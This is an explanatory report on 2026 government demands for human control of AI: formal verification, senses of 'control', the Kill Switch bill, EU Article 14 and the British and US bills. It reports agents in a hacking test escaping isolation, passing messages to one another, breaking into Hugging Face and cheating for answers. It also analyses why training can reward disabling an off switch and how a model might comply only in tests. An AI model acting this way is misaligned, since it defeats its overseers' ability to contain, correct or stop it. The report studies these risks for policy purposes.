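# Government duties to keep AI under human control, and what "provably safe" AI means

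## Background: the demands of 2026 and what it means to prove something about a machine

In 2026 political leaders in Britain and the United States began to demand that humans keep control of artificial intelligence (AI). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged all nations to adopt the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", as quoted in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Two months earlier Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all domains. According to *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (Fortune, 2026), the bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal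 approval before any such system goes into use.

These demands concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and whatever comes after them. To meet the demands, someone would have to establish, for example, that people can always stop a machine, or that it will never do a particular kind of harm. Engineers have long established such facts about bridges, aircraft and computer chips. AI models acquire their behavior differently from all of these, and two events of 2026 made that difference a political issue.

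### The July incident and the September resignation

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had announced days earlier that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) identified two of the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never meant to release.

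An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions in a computer system or in the world, such as running commands, opening files and sending requests, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns within days of the disclosure, described a change "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions" in a report his office republished as *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A company can run a single model as many agents at once, which is why some accounts of the events in July mention two models, while *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, counts more than 1,000 agents.

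OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking a hacking test of 898 tasks, each of which required them to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of those tasks. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and mostly from one another. They got around both restrictions, left messages that other agents picked up, and searched outside services, including Hugging Face, for the answers. Of the tasks mentioned in these messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating by then, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grading program to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

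Some of this was specific to the test, which was a hacking task. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it had removed safeguards that its public products have. The incident therefore doesn't show how the models behave in ordinary office work. But the isolation was supposed to hold whatever the agents tried, and it failed without the people in charge noticing. One OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about it. The alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion came on 19 July, eight days after agents had begun running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's staff had detected and stopped the activity on their side. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

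On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced his resignation in a post on X. He had spent three years in research at Anthropic and OpenAI and accused both of acting irresponsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026). By the next day the post had more than 115 million views, and Coxon told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested.

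Giving up the shares is a reason to believe Coxon is sincere, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is right. The House of Lords Library reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The July incident is firmer evidence because there are logs of it, but it shows only that agents can defeat a particular set of barriers. OpenAI was still able to shut the prototype down afterwards.

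The resignation may have influenced Congress as much as the break-in did. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that the resignation was the main motive for a safety bill that senators of both parties were negotiating within two days of Coxon's post. In a letter on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups cited both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers and asked the Senate for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards".

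### What a learned system is

A letter to the AI companies from Senator Bernie Sanders's office describes their product as "a technology that nobody can fully understand, predict or control". The part about understanding is close to literally true because of how developers make these systems.

A programmer writes traffic-light software as a set of rules, such as "if a car is waiting on the side road and the main road has had a green light for thirty seconds, change the lights." When the lights malfunction, another programmer can look for the faulty rule and correct it. A learned system has no such list of rules, and its behaviour comes from numbers called weights, which are set by a process called training.

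A system with a single weight can show how training works. Suppose it predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance in miles by a weight *w*, which starts at 2. The first example is a five-mile trip that cost £15. The system predicts £10, which is £5 too low. The training program measures the error, usually as a square, here (5*w* − 15)², and calculates how the error would change if *w* changed slightly. At *w* = 2 that slope is −50, so increasing *w* slightly would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.004, the program changes the weight to 2 + 0.004 × 50 = 2.2. After thousands of trips, *w* settles near 3, if that is what taxis charge per mile, without anyone having entered that value.

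All frontier models are neural networks, learned systems that chain together enormous numbers of multiplications. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear step (such as replacing negative totals with zero) and passes the outcome to further units. Large language models have billions of weights, and the biggest have far more. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

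Behavior that scores well can differ from what the developers had in mind. OpenAI's August account describes a well-known case from about a decade ago, of an agent learning to play a boat-racing game. The score went up whenever the boat hit certain targets, and the agent learned to circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race.

When a model has one weight, anybody can read off its rule, such as £3 a mile. When it has billions, the developer can print out every number and still not know what rules the model follows. Each weight affects many behaviours and each behaviour depends on many weights, so no single weight stands for "stay off the internet". Researchers have found some patterns inside networks that correspond to recognisable ideas, but they cannot translate a whole frontier model into rules that a person could check.

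OpenAI's own inquiry illustrates this. The company had the weights of the model that did most of the damage, as well as its training records. To find out why the model had acted as it did, the investigators read transcripts of its training and test runs. They found that during one training run, agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and for weak points in their surroundings, and that training had rewarded this. They concluded that it "may have contributed" to the model's behavior. Ordinary software can be baffling too, but its engineers can at least hope to trace a fault to a line of code.

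### Testing a machine and proving something about it

Testing means running a machine in a number of situations and watching what happens. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case covered by stated assumptions. Chip designers use it routinely. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, set out the three things that anyone who wants such a proof has to supply:

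- *S*, a mathematical model of the system;
- *E*, a mathematical model of the environment in which it runs;
- Φ (the Greek letter phi), the property that the system is supposed to have.

A program called a verifier takes *S*, *E* and Φ and returns YES or NO. YES means that *S*, running in *E*, satisfies Φ. A NO usually comes with a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends in a violation of Φ.

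Take the lights at a crossroads. The property Φ is that the main road and the side road never both show green. The system *S* is the controller, which is always in one of four states:

| State | Main road | Side road | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | red | goes to state 2 when a car waits on the side road |
| 2 | amber | red | goes to state 3 after three seconds |
| 3 | red | green | goes to state 4 when a car waits on the main road |
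| 4 | red | amber | goes to state 1 after three seconds |

The environment *E* is the traffic, which the controller detects only through two sensors, one on each road. Cars may arrive in any order and at any time.

A tester could watch the crossing for a month, or feed the controller ten thousand invented traffic patterns. It would be encouraging if the two roads never showed green at the same time, but no tester could try every pattern. Two sensors that are each on or off give four possible readings every second, so one minute of traffic has 4⁶⁰ possible sequences of readings, a number with 37 digits.

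The proof covers every possible pattern of traffic in a few lines. The controller starts in state 1, where only one road has green. Whatever the sensors read, it either stays in its current state or moves to another of the four states in the table. No row of the table has green in both columns, so no pattern of traffic, however long, can lead to two green lights.

Now suppose an engineer adds a switch that lets a fire crew turn the side road green at once. Testers who try the switch only while the main road is red will find nothing wrong. A verifier checks the switch in every state and returns NO, giving a press in state 1 as the counterexample. Pressing it in state 2 is also dangerous, because the side road turns green while cars are still passing the amber on the main road. But Φ forbids only two greens, because whoever wrote it forgot about amber. The verifier checks only Φ, so it does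 not report this case as a violation.

The proof does not cover drivers who ignore the lights. Φ describes only the lamps, so it remains true even if a car runs a red light and hits another. One could replace Φ with the property people care about, that no two cars collide, but then the drivers belong to *E* and the proof needs an assumption about them. If the assumption is that every driver stops at red, the proof does not apply once a driver fails to stop. If drivers may do anything, the verifier will correctly return NO for any crossing anyone could build.

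Seshia and colleagues describe the same problem for self-driving cars. In rush-hour traffic, they argue, it may be impossible even to list everything in the environment that matters, and a model that allowed for any behaviour would overwhelm engineers with false alarms. Researchers can fit models of human drivers to data, but the resulting proof is only as reliable as the data.

*S* and Φ also cause problems when the machine is a learned system. In traditional verification, as Seshia and colleagues put it, the system is "precisely known", because it is a program or a circuit diagram that somebody wrote. A trained network is precisely known in the sense that its owner has every weight, but in 2017 they already thought it hard to model a network with thousands of weights in a form that a verifier could use. They also ask what the specification Φ would be for a component that tells human beings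 apart from other objects in a camera image. Nobody has a mathematical definition of what a person looks like, and "remains under human control" must be even harder to define.

The July incident can be described in the same terms, although OpenAI had never claimed to have a proof. The agents' isolation depended on an assumption about *E*, that the one piece of outside software they could reach would not let them through to the internet. The software had a flaw that nobody knew about, so the assumption was false, and even a flawless proof that relied on it would not have applied to the actual computers.

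### What is being demanded, and whether anyone can meet it

Before a parliament can write the demands of 2026 into law, it has to define "control" and "proof". "Control" could mean that an operator can switch off one agent, or that elected governments decide the direction of the technology. "Proof" could mean legal evidence or a mathematical theorem. In mid-September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company could supply this legal kind of proof with documents and witnesses.

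Another question is whether anyone can meet the demand. Burnham's warning in November drew on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. The prime minister read out the institute's belief, which it called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also wrote that, for substantially more capable systems, there is "no reliable evidence" that the safety techniques developers use now "will be adequate" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

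## What "human control" of an AI system can mean

Burnham's principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, leaves open what the humans have to be able to do. People who write laws and company policies use "control" in at least four senses. An agent that pays a company's invoices can illustrate them:

- *Approval*: a person reviews each payment before the money moves.
- *Interruption*: people can halt the agent or switch it off, whether or not anyone looked at the payments beforehand.
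- *Non-resistance*: the agent does not evade, deceive or disable the people and programs that try to stop or correct it. AI researchers call this property corrigibility.
- *Collective control*: human institutions such as parliaments, courts and regulators keep the power to decide where AI development goes, including whether anyone may build such agents at all.

Approval and interruption depend largely on what people build around a model, such as a queue of requests awaiting approval or a power switch. Non-resistance depends on how the model behaves, and therefore on its training. Collective control can fail even if every AI agent is obedient, for instance if one company owns them all and is accountable to nobody.

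### What the laws, bills and codes require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, "Human oversight", applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

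The article mostly requires that people be able to interrupt a system and overrule it. It makes human approval compulsory only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. The article treats a system as a tool that may malfunction, and has no rule for one that works against its overseers. None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

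The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is also mainly about interruption. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, although the draft is dated 13 July. It would cover any company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules.

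A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. Any of the following incidents would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order such steps, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
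- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and logs, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check that it had. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

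Sabotage and concealment are failures of non-resistance, so the bill defines the emergency using a different sense of control from the one it uses to define the remedy. Its definition of loss of control is also broader than usual, because it counts any scenario in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if people could stop the system at once. Read literally, the definition would include the boat that circled for points if it had cost enough to train.

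These incidents don't count if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July break-in, which supporters cite as the reason for the bill, began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not apply. Others could respond that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. As the bill is drafted, a court would have to decide.

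A draft US defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel using weapons "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase comes from an existing Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09, and has lacked a clear definition. The bill would make it somewhat more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or terminate its operation, and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets.

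One of the bills the committee drew on, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The committee would regulate such weapons and, Liang writes, largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of them. The human judgment can therefore come when a commander decides where, when and against what to release the weapon, without a person approving each strike. The committee's text flatly forbids AI to make the launch decision only for nuclear weapons.

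How much human judgment is appropriate depends on what happens when the weapon fails. Senator Chris Coons's bill, which the committee's text largely follows, would separate weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they do not act as designed from those that pose a moderate to high risk (U.S. Senate, 2026). The committee's text is not law, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. On 5 June President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 (Small Wars Journal), so the executive branch may redefine "appropriate" judgment before Congress does.

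Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published on 14 September, concerns the behaviour of the models themselves. The 37-page document is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

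Those rules require non-resistance, but the stated aim, that humans keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence, is collective control. Making a model shut down whenever its operator tells it to doesn't determine who the operators are or what they may build next.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

A machine with no wish to survive may still need a rule about accepting shutdown, because the way developers score agents during training can reward disabling the off switch. Suppose an agent earns one point for finishing a task and nothing otherwise, and people interrupt it with probability *p*. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it first disables the switch, and the time and effort this takes lower its score by *c* points, its expected score is 1 − *c*. Whenever *c* is smaller than *p*, disabling the switch scores better, so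 training will tend to favour it if the agent ever tries it.

Awarding points for being stopped creates other problems. If a shutdown earns more than a finished task, the agent scores best by provoking one. If both earn the same, the agent has no reason to fight the off switch, but also no reason to keep it working or to build one into the programs it writes. Soares and colleagues examined schemes of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found none with all the properties they wanted.

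Frontier models do not calculate expected points like this, and developers can penalise resistance when they see it. So the sum describes a pressure that training can create, but doesn't predict what a particular model will do. It does explain why Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks loss of control as a separate capability, meaning a model's ability to undermine human control, for example by deception.

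### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons began to ask for "meaningful" human control because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on has control only in name. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase using two conditions.

The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of its designers and users, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings, however many layers of software lie in between. For example, a weapon must change its behaviour if its target turns out to be a school bus, because the commander's reasons for firing no longer hold. The *tracing* condition requires the system's effects to be traceable to at least one designer or user who can understand its capabilities and see that others may rightly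 hold them responsible.

Neither condition requires a person to approve or interrupt what the system does. A car's airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, before anyone could do either. It still does well on both conditions, because it inflates in the circumstances its engineers planned for, and those engineers know what it does.

In the July incident, the agents responded to the grade they expected rather than the purpose of the test, which is a failure of tracking. Tracing is also in doubt, because the staff who knew about the forbidden internet access were not the leaders with the authority to act on it.

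Legislators find tracing easier to write into law than tracking. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's bill on military AI, would give the Pentagon 90 days to issue rules for a clear chain of command for each system. A chain of command identifies someone to answer for a bad outcome, but tracing also requires that this person understood the system. Tracking is harder to legislate because somebody must first decide whose reasons count when designers, users and the public disagree.

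### Where the senses come apart

A human overseer may approve everything an AI system suggests. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output automation bias, and it affects experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans on a standard scale with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 scans, they deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%.

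The experiment was small, and the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Still, they rated scans one at a time in their own speciality, which is a more favourable setting than reviewing a long queue of an agent's requests. Reviewing such a queue is harder when bad requests are rare. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, an overseer who approves all of them without reading is right 99.9% of the time, so a good record is almost no evidence that they would catch the fraud. Human approval in such a system exists only on paper, because the person signing does not understand what they are approving.

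Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that systems be supplied in a form that enables overseers to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this puts the duty mainly on the developer and does not adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, if a hospital expects a radiologist to clear a scan every minute, the radiologist will rely too much on the system however well the developer wrote the warning about automation bias.

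Even diligent reviewers can be too slow to approve every action an AI system takes. If 1,000 agents, roughly the number that Sanders's office counted in July, each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 360,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action could check 120 an hour, so the company would need 3,000 reviewers working without a break. It could have people approve only the risky actions, if someone could identify them in advance. It could also have another AI model check every action and alert people to problems, but then people would control the agents only to the extent that the monitoring model was accurate and did not conceal the agents' misconduct.

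Interruption copes better with the speed of AI agents, because one order can stop them all at once. But someone first has to notice that they need stopping, which took OpenAI more than a week in July. In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin, whose company sells software for supervising AI, says, "Detection is the real bottleneck." Marlin adds that stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, such as gaining a foothold in someone else's network.

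People can also lose the practical ability to switch off an AI system by coming to depend on it, even if the system doesn't resist. The operators of a hospital or power grid, for example, would not dare to shut down a system if they had no fallback. The Kill Switch bill would therefore require the department to consider the risk that a shutdown disrupts critical infrastructure, and whether to require a fallback, such as a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

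Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets anyone download the model and run it on their own machines. Whether such a model is under human control depends on which humans are meant. Each person with a copy can approve its actions and turn it off, but the developer can turn off only its own servers, and neither it nor a government can recall the copies. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further and remove any readiness to stop that the developer had instilled.

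The Kill Switch bill barely addresses this case. It covers companies that offer access through a hosted service or a similar mechanism, and mentions how a company releases weights only as a factor for the department to consider when it updates its definitions. Marlin objects that bad actors "can run open or foreign copies no US order can reach". Lieu replies, in effect, that the trouble has so far come from closed models. In an interview reported by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), he said that "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers keep the weights to themselves, were already hacking other companies without authorisation.

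An AI system can be under human control even if most people and most governments have no control over it. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes governments growing wary of Washington's apparent control over the American models that people use around the world. Outside the United States, it can look like an advantage that Washington cannot turn off a downloaded model. Some British politicians want their own government to be able to turn off AI systems. According to Computer Weekly, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in an emergency. But a British order could not easily stop a model that runs in Texas.

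The hardest case is when people approve a successor model whose design they cannot follow. Suppose an AI model writes the training program and most of the tests for its successor, and the company's board approves the release after reading a summary that the same model wrote. Even if a regulator also approves the release and the off switch works, nobody in the chain can foresee what the successor might do, so the tracing condition fails.

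Ministers can responsibly approve vaccines and power stations whose workings they could not explain, because they rely on specialists who understand the design and do not work for the manufacturer. With a successor model, however, there may be no such specialists, or they may have only the older model's account to go on. This is already partly the case, as OpenAI's inquiry into the July break-in showed, though its investigators at least knew what they had trained the model to do. If people lose that knowledge too, a regulator will still have the legal power to refuse a model but no basis for deciding when to use that power.

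Developers could avoid this by building only systems that specialists can still judge. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* proposes something similar, with systems that tend to be specific to one domain and are not highly autonomous. A company that accepted such limits alone might fall behind its competitors, so the proposal probably needs collective control to work.

### What an inspector could check

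Interruption is the easiest kind of human control to inspect. An inspector can order an unannounced shutdown and time how long the last copy takes to stop responding. The Kill Switch bill provides for audits and on-site inspections after a company confirms that it has carried out an order. It doesn't require drills beforehand, though the agency could presumably require them in its rules.

To check that actions were approved, an inspector can search the logs for any that took effect without a signature. Finding none shows that the approval step exists. To learn whether overseers are reviewing the actions they sign, the inspector would have to add known bad actions to the queue and count how many are approved, much as Dratsch and colleagues did with wrong suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier see difficulties in enforcing Article 14's rule on awareness of automation bias. A miss rate on planted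 errors would be easier to enforce because a regulator can set a maximum.

It is much harder to verify that a model won't resist being stopped. An inspector can tell a model to stop halfway through a thousand different tasks and record whether it does. The results are useful evidence about those tasks, but nobody can safely test a capable model in the more worrying situations, where resistance could succeed. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might also comply only in tests. The Kill Switch bill makes concealing an "intention" grounds for a shutdown order, but no inspector can identify a model's intentions by reading its weights.

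For collective control, an inspector could establish that a licensing law exists, that the regulator employs people able to assess an application, and that a refusal would be binding. Better evidence would be a case in which a government said no to a powerful company and the company obeyed. One such case may be the US government's June 2026 order to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, on national security grounds, reported in TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The order came before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill.

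## What a duty on governments would oblige them to do

The US government's order against Anthropic's models in June shows that a government can stop a powerful developer. Burnham's principle seems to go further, because "must" suggests that governments owe people something. Their obligations would depend on the kind of rule that legislators or diplomats turn the principle into.

Food hygiene has the same kinds of rule. A health minister who says that everyone must be able to trust their food is stating a political principle, and nobody can sue over it. If a law says that an inspector *may* close a dirty kitchen, it creates a power. The inspector can choose not to use it, and a customer who falls ill will rarely persuade a court that the inspector had to. If the law says that the council *must* inspect every kitchen once a year, the council has a duty and breaks the law if it misses one. A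 ban on selling rotten meat is a prohibition, which binds the butcher and leaves the government to catch and prosecute offenders.

In a statement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, Representative Casar complains that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The proposals of 2026 would regulate it through very different combinations of principles, powers, duties and prohibitions, and their titles don't reliably show which combination each one uses.

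### Duties of effort and duties of result

International lawyers also distinguish duties by what it takes to fulfil them. A duty of result requires a state to bring about a stated outcome, however hard that is. A duty of effort, usually called a duty of conduct, requires a state to do what a responsible government reasonably could, and the state can comply even if the harm happens anyway.

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a duty of result. Members with stockpiles had to destroy them by April 2012 at the latest. The United States didn't finish until 2023, so it missed the deadline even though nobody doubted that it was trying.

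In 2007, in the case that Bosnia brought against Serbia over the massacre at Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide is a duty of effort. A state does not have to succeed, but it must use all the means reasonably available to it from the moment it learns of a serious risk. Serbia breached this duty because it had influence over the killers and did nothing with it. Showing that intervention would have failed would have been no defence. The judges also held that a state with more influence over events has to do more. By that standard, the United States and China would have to do far more about AI than Greece would, because they can give orders to the leading developers.

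In the same judgment, the court said that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. A duty to prevent loss of control over AI would be almost useless if it worked this way, because a court could find a breach only after people had lost control.

A dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river suggests a way round this. In 2010 the court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and consult before authorising the mills, although Argentina had not proved that they polluted the river. A treaty on AI could similarly oblige states to inspect developers, report incidents and warn one another, and a state could breach any of these duties before anything went wrong.

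If Burnham's principle were a duty of result, a government would breach it as soon as people lost control of a system for which the government was responsible. To be sure of complying, it would have to forbid every system that it was not certain people could control. If the principle were a duty of effort, development could continue with safety methods that might fail, provided that the government had done what one could reasonably expect. The choice between the two readings is urgent because the AI Security Institute has doubts about those methods.

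### What each proposal would create

| Proposal | Kind of rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham's principle and the Manchester Compact | political principle | announced; agreement planned for 2027 | no court; voters and other governments can apply pressure |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | prohibition, powers, duties of effort | introduced in September without government support | prosecutors; judges, if a minister neglects a duty |
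| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | prohibition, with a pause on advanced development | introduced in September | a new federal agency; prosecutors |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | reporting duty on companies, powers for a state office | introduced on 7 December | the state |
| US and Chinese statements | political principle | made around summits and conferences | nobody |
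| Council of Europe AI convention | treaty duties, mostly of effort | signed by Britain in 2024 | the other member states, by diplomacy |
| Greek constitutional clause | depends on the wording | proposed | Greek courts |

#### Statements of principle

The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails from Burnham's statement of 30 November. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

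Parliament could fairly easily make incident reporting and outside checks legal duties for companies, because it is simple to tell whether a company reported an incident on time. But no government can make AI do what people want by passing a law. For now, Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. The same announcement does include a duty, but it concerns cyberattacks. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would oblige essential services, data centres and others to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that fall short could face fines.

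Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree to a Manchester Compact. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, The Straits Times reports. The G20 includes both the United States and China, as few other bodies interested in AI safety do. But it has no court, and its declarations are not treaties. Unless members write the compact into their own laws, a government that ignored it would face only diplomatic consequences.

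American and Chinese leaders have made similar statements. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026), no written statement after the talks included that agreement. Without a common text, neither government can show that the other has broken its word. Xi had also said at a conference in Shanghai that AI will "always remain under human control", as quoted in Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026), but in that translation his statement is a prediction and doesn't commit China to anything.

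#### The British bill

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill contains prohibitions, powers and duties. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that the campaign group wrote the bill with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg. The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare AI with human ability. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* gives nearly the same wording for the definition in the bill that Sobel introduced on 8 September, though other clauses may have changed since the draft.

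Developing such a system, intentionally or recklessly, would be a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally have to order the destruction of the model's weights. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research, which the draft defines as AI systems doing a substantial part of AI research and shaping its aims or methods without a person approving those aims or methods before each major stage. A developer could therefore still use AI heavily in research if people approved each stage, but automation bias makes it likely that they would do so without proper scrutiny.

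The draft also gives the home secretary powers to send inspectors, suspend activities and issue emergency directions. A direction could last six months, and the home secretary could issue one to a company that had broken no law. These powers are optional because the clauses use the word "may", so a home secretary who feared a quarrel with the US government could leave them unused.

Under other clauses, which use the word "must", the home secretary would have to lay down precautions for developers, publish the reasoning behind them and review it at least every six months. Emergency plans would also be required, with an exercise every six months to test them. The home secretary would also have to "seek to secure" an international agreement that bans superintelligence worldwide. This duty requires only an effort, because a British minister cannot make other countries, such as China, sign.

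A duty to "seek" something takes little effort to fulfil, and the draft supplements it with smaller duties that are easier to check. The home secretary would have to convene an international ministerial meeting in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament on the steps taken towards an agreement. A judge could find the minister in breach for failing to hold a meeting, but probably not for holding meetings that achieved nothing, and no clause makes the government legally answerable for keeping AI under control.

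The bill is unlikely to pass. Sobel introduced it under a procedure that gives backbench MPs a short slot to argue for a new law, and such bills rarely succeed without government support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Burnham to back the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It remained open to narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

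#### The American bills

The federal bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to its sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar). One definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers a system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. The first definition could apply to a system that always obeyed people. The second is closer to Sobel's, because it depends on what the system could do to human institutions.

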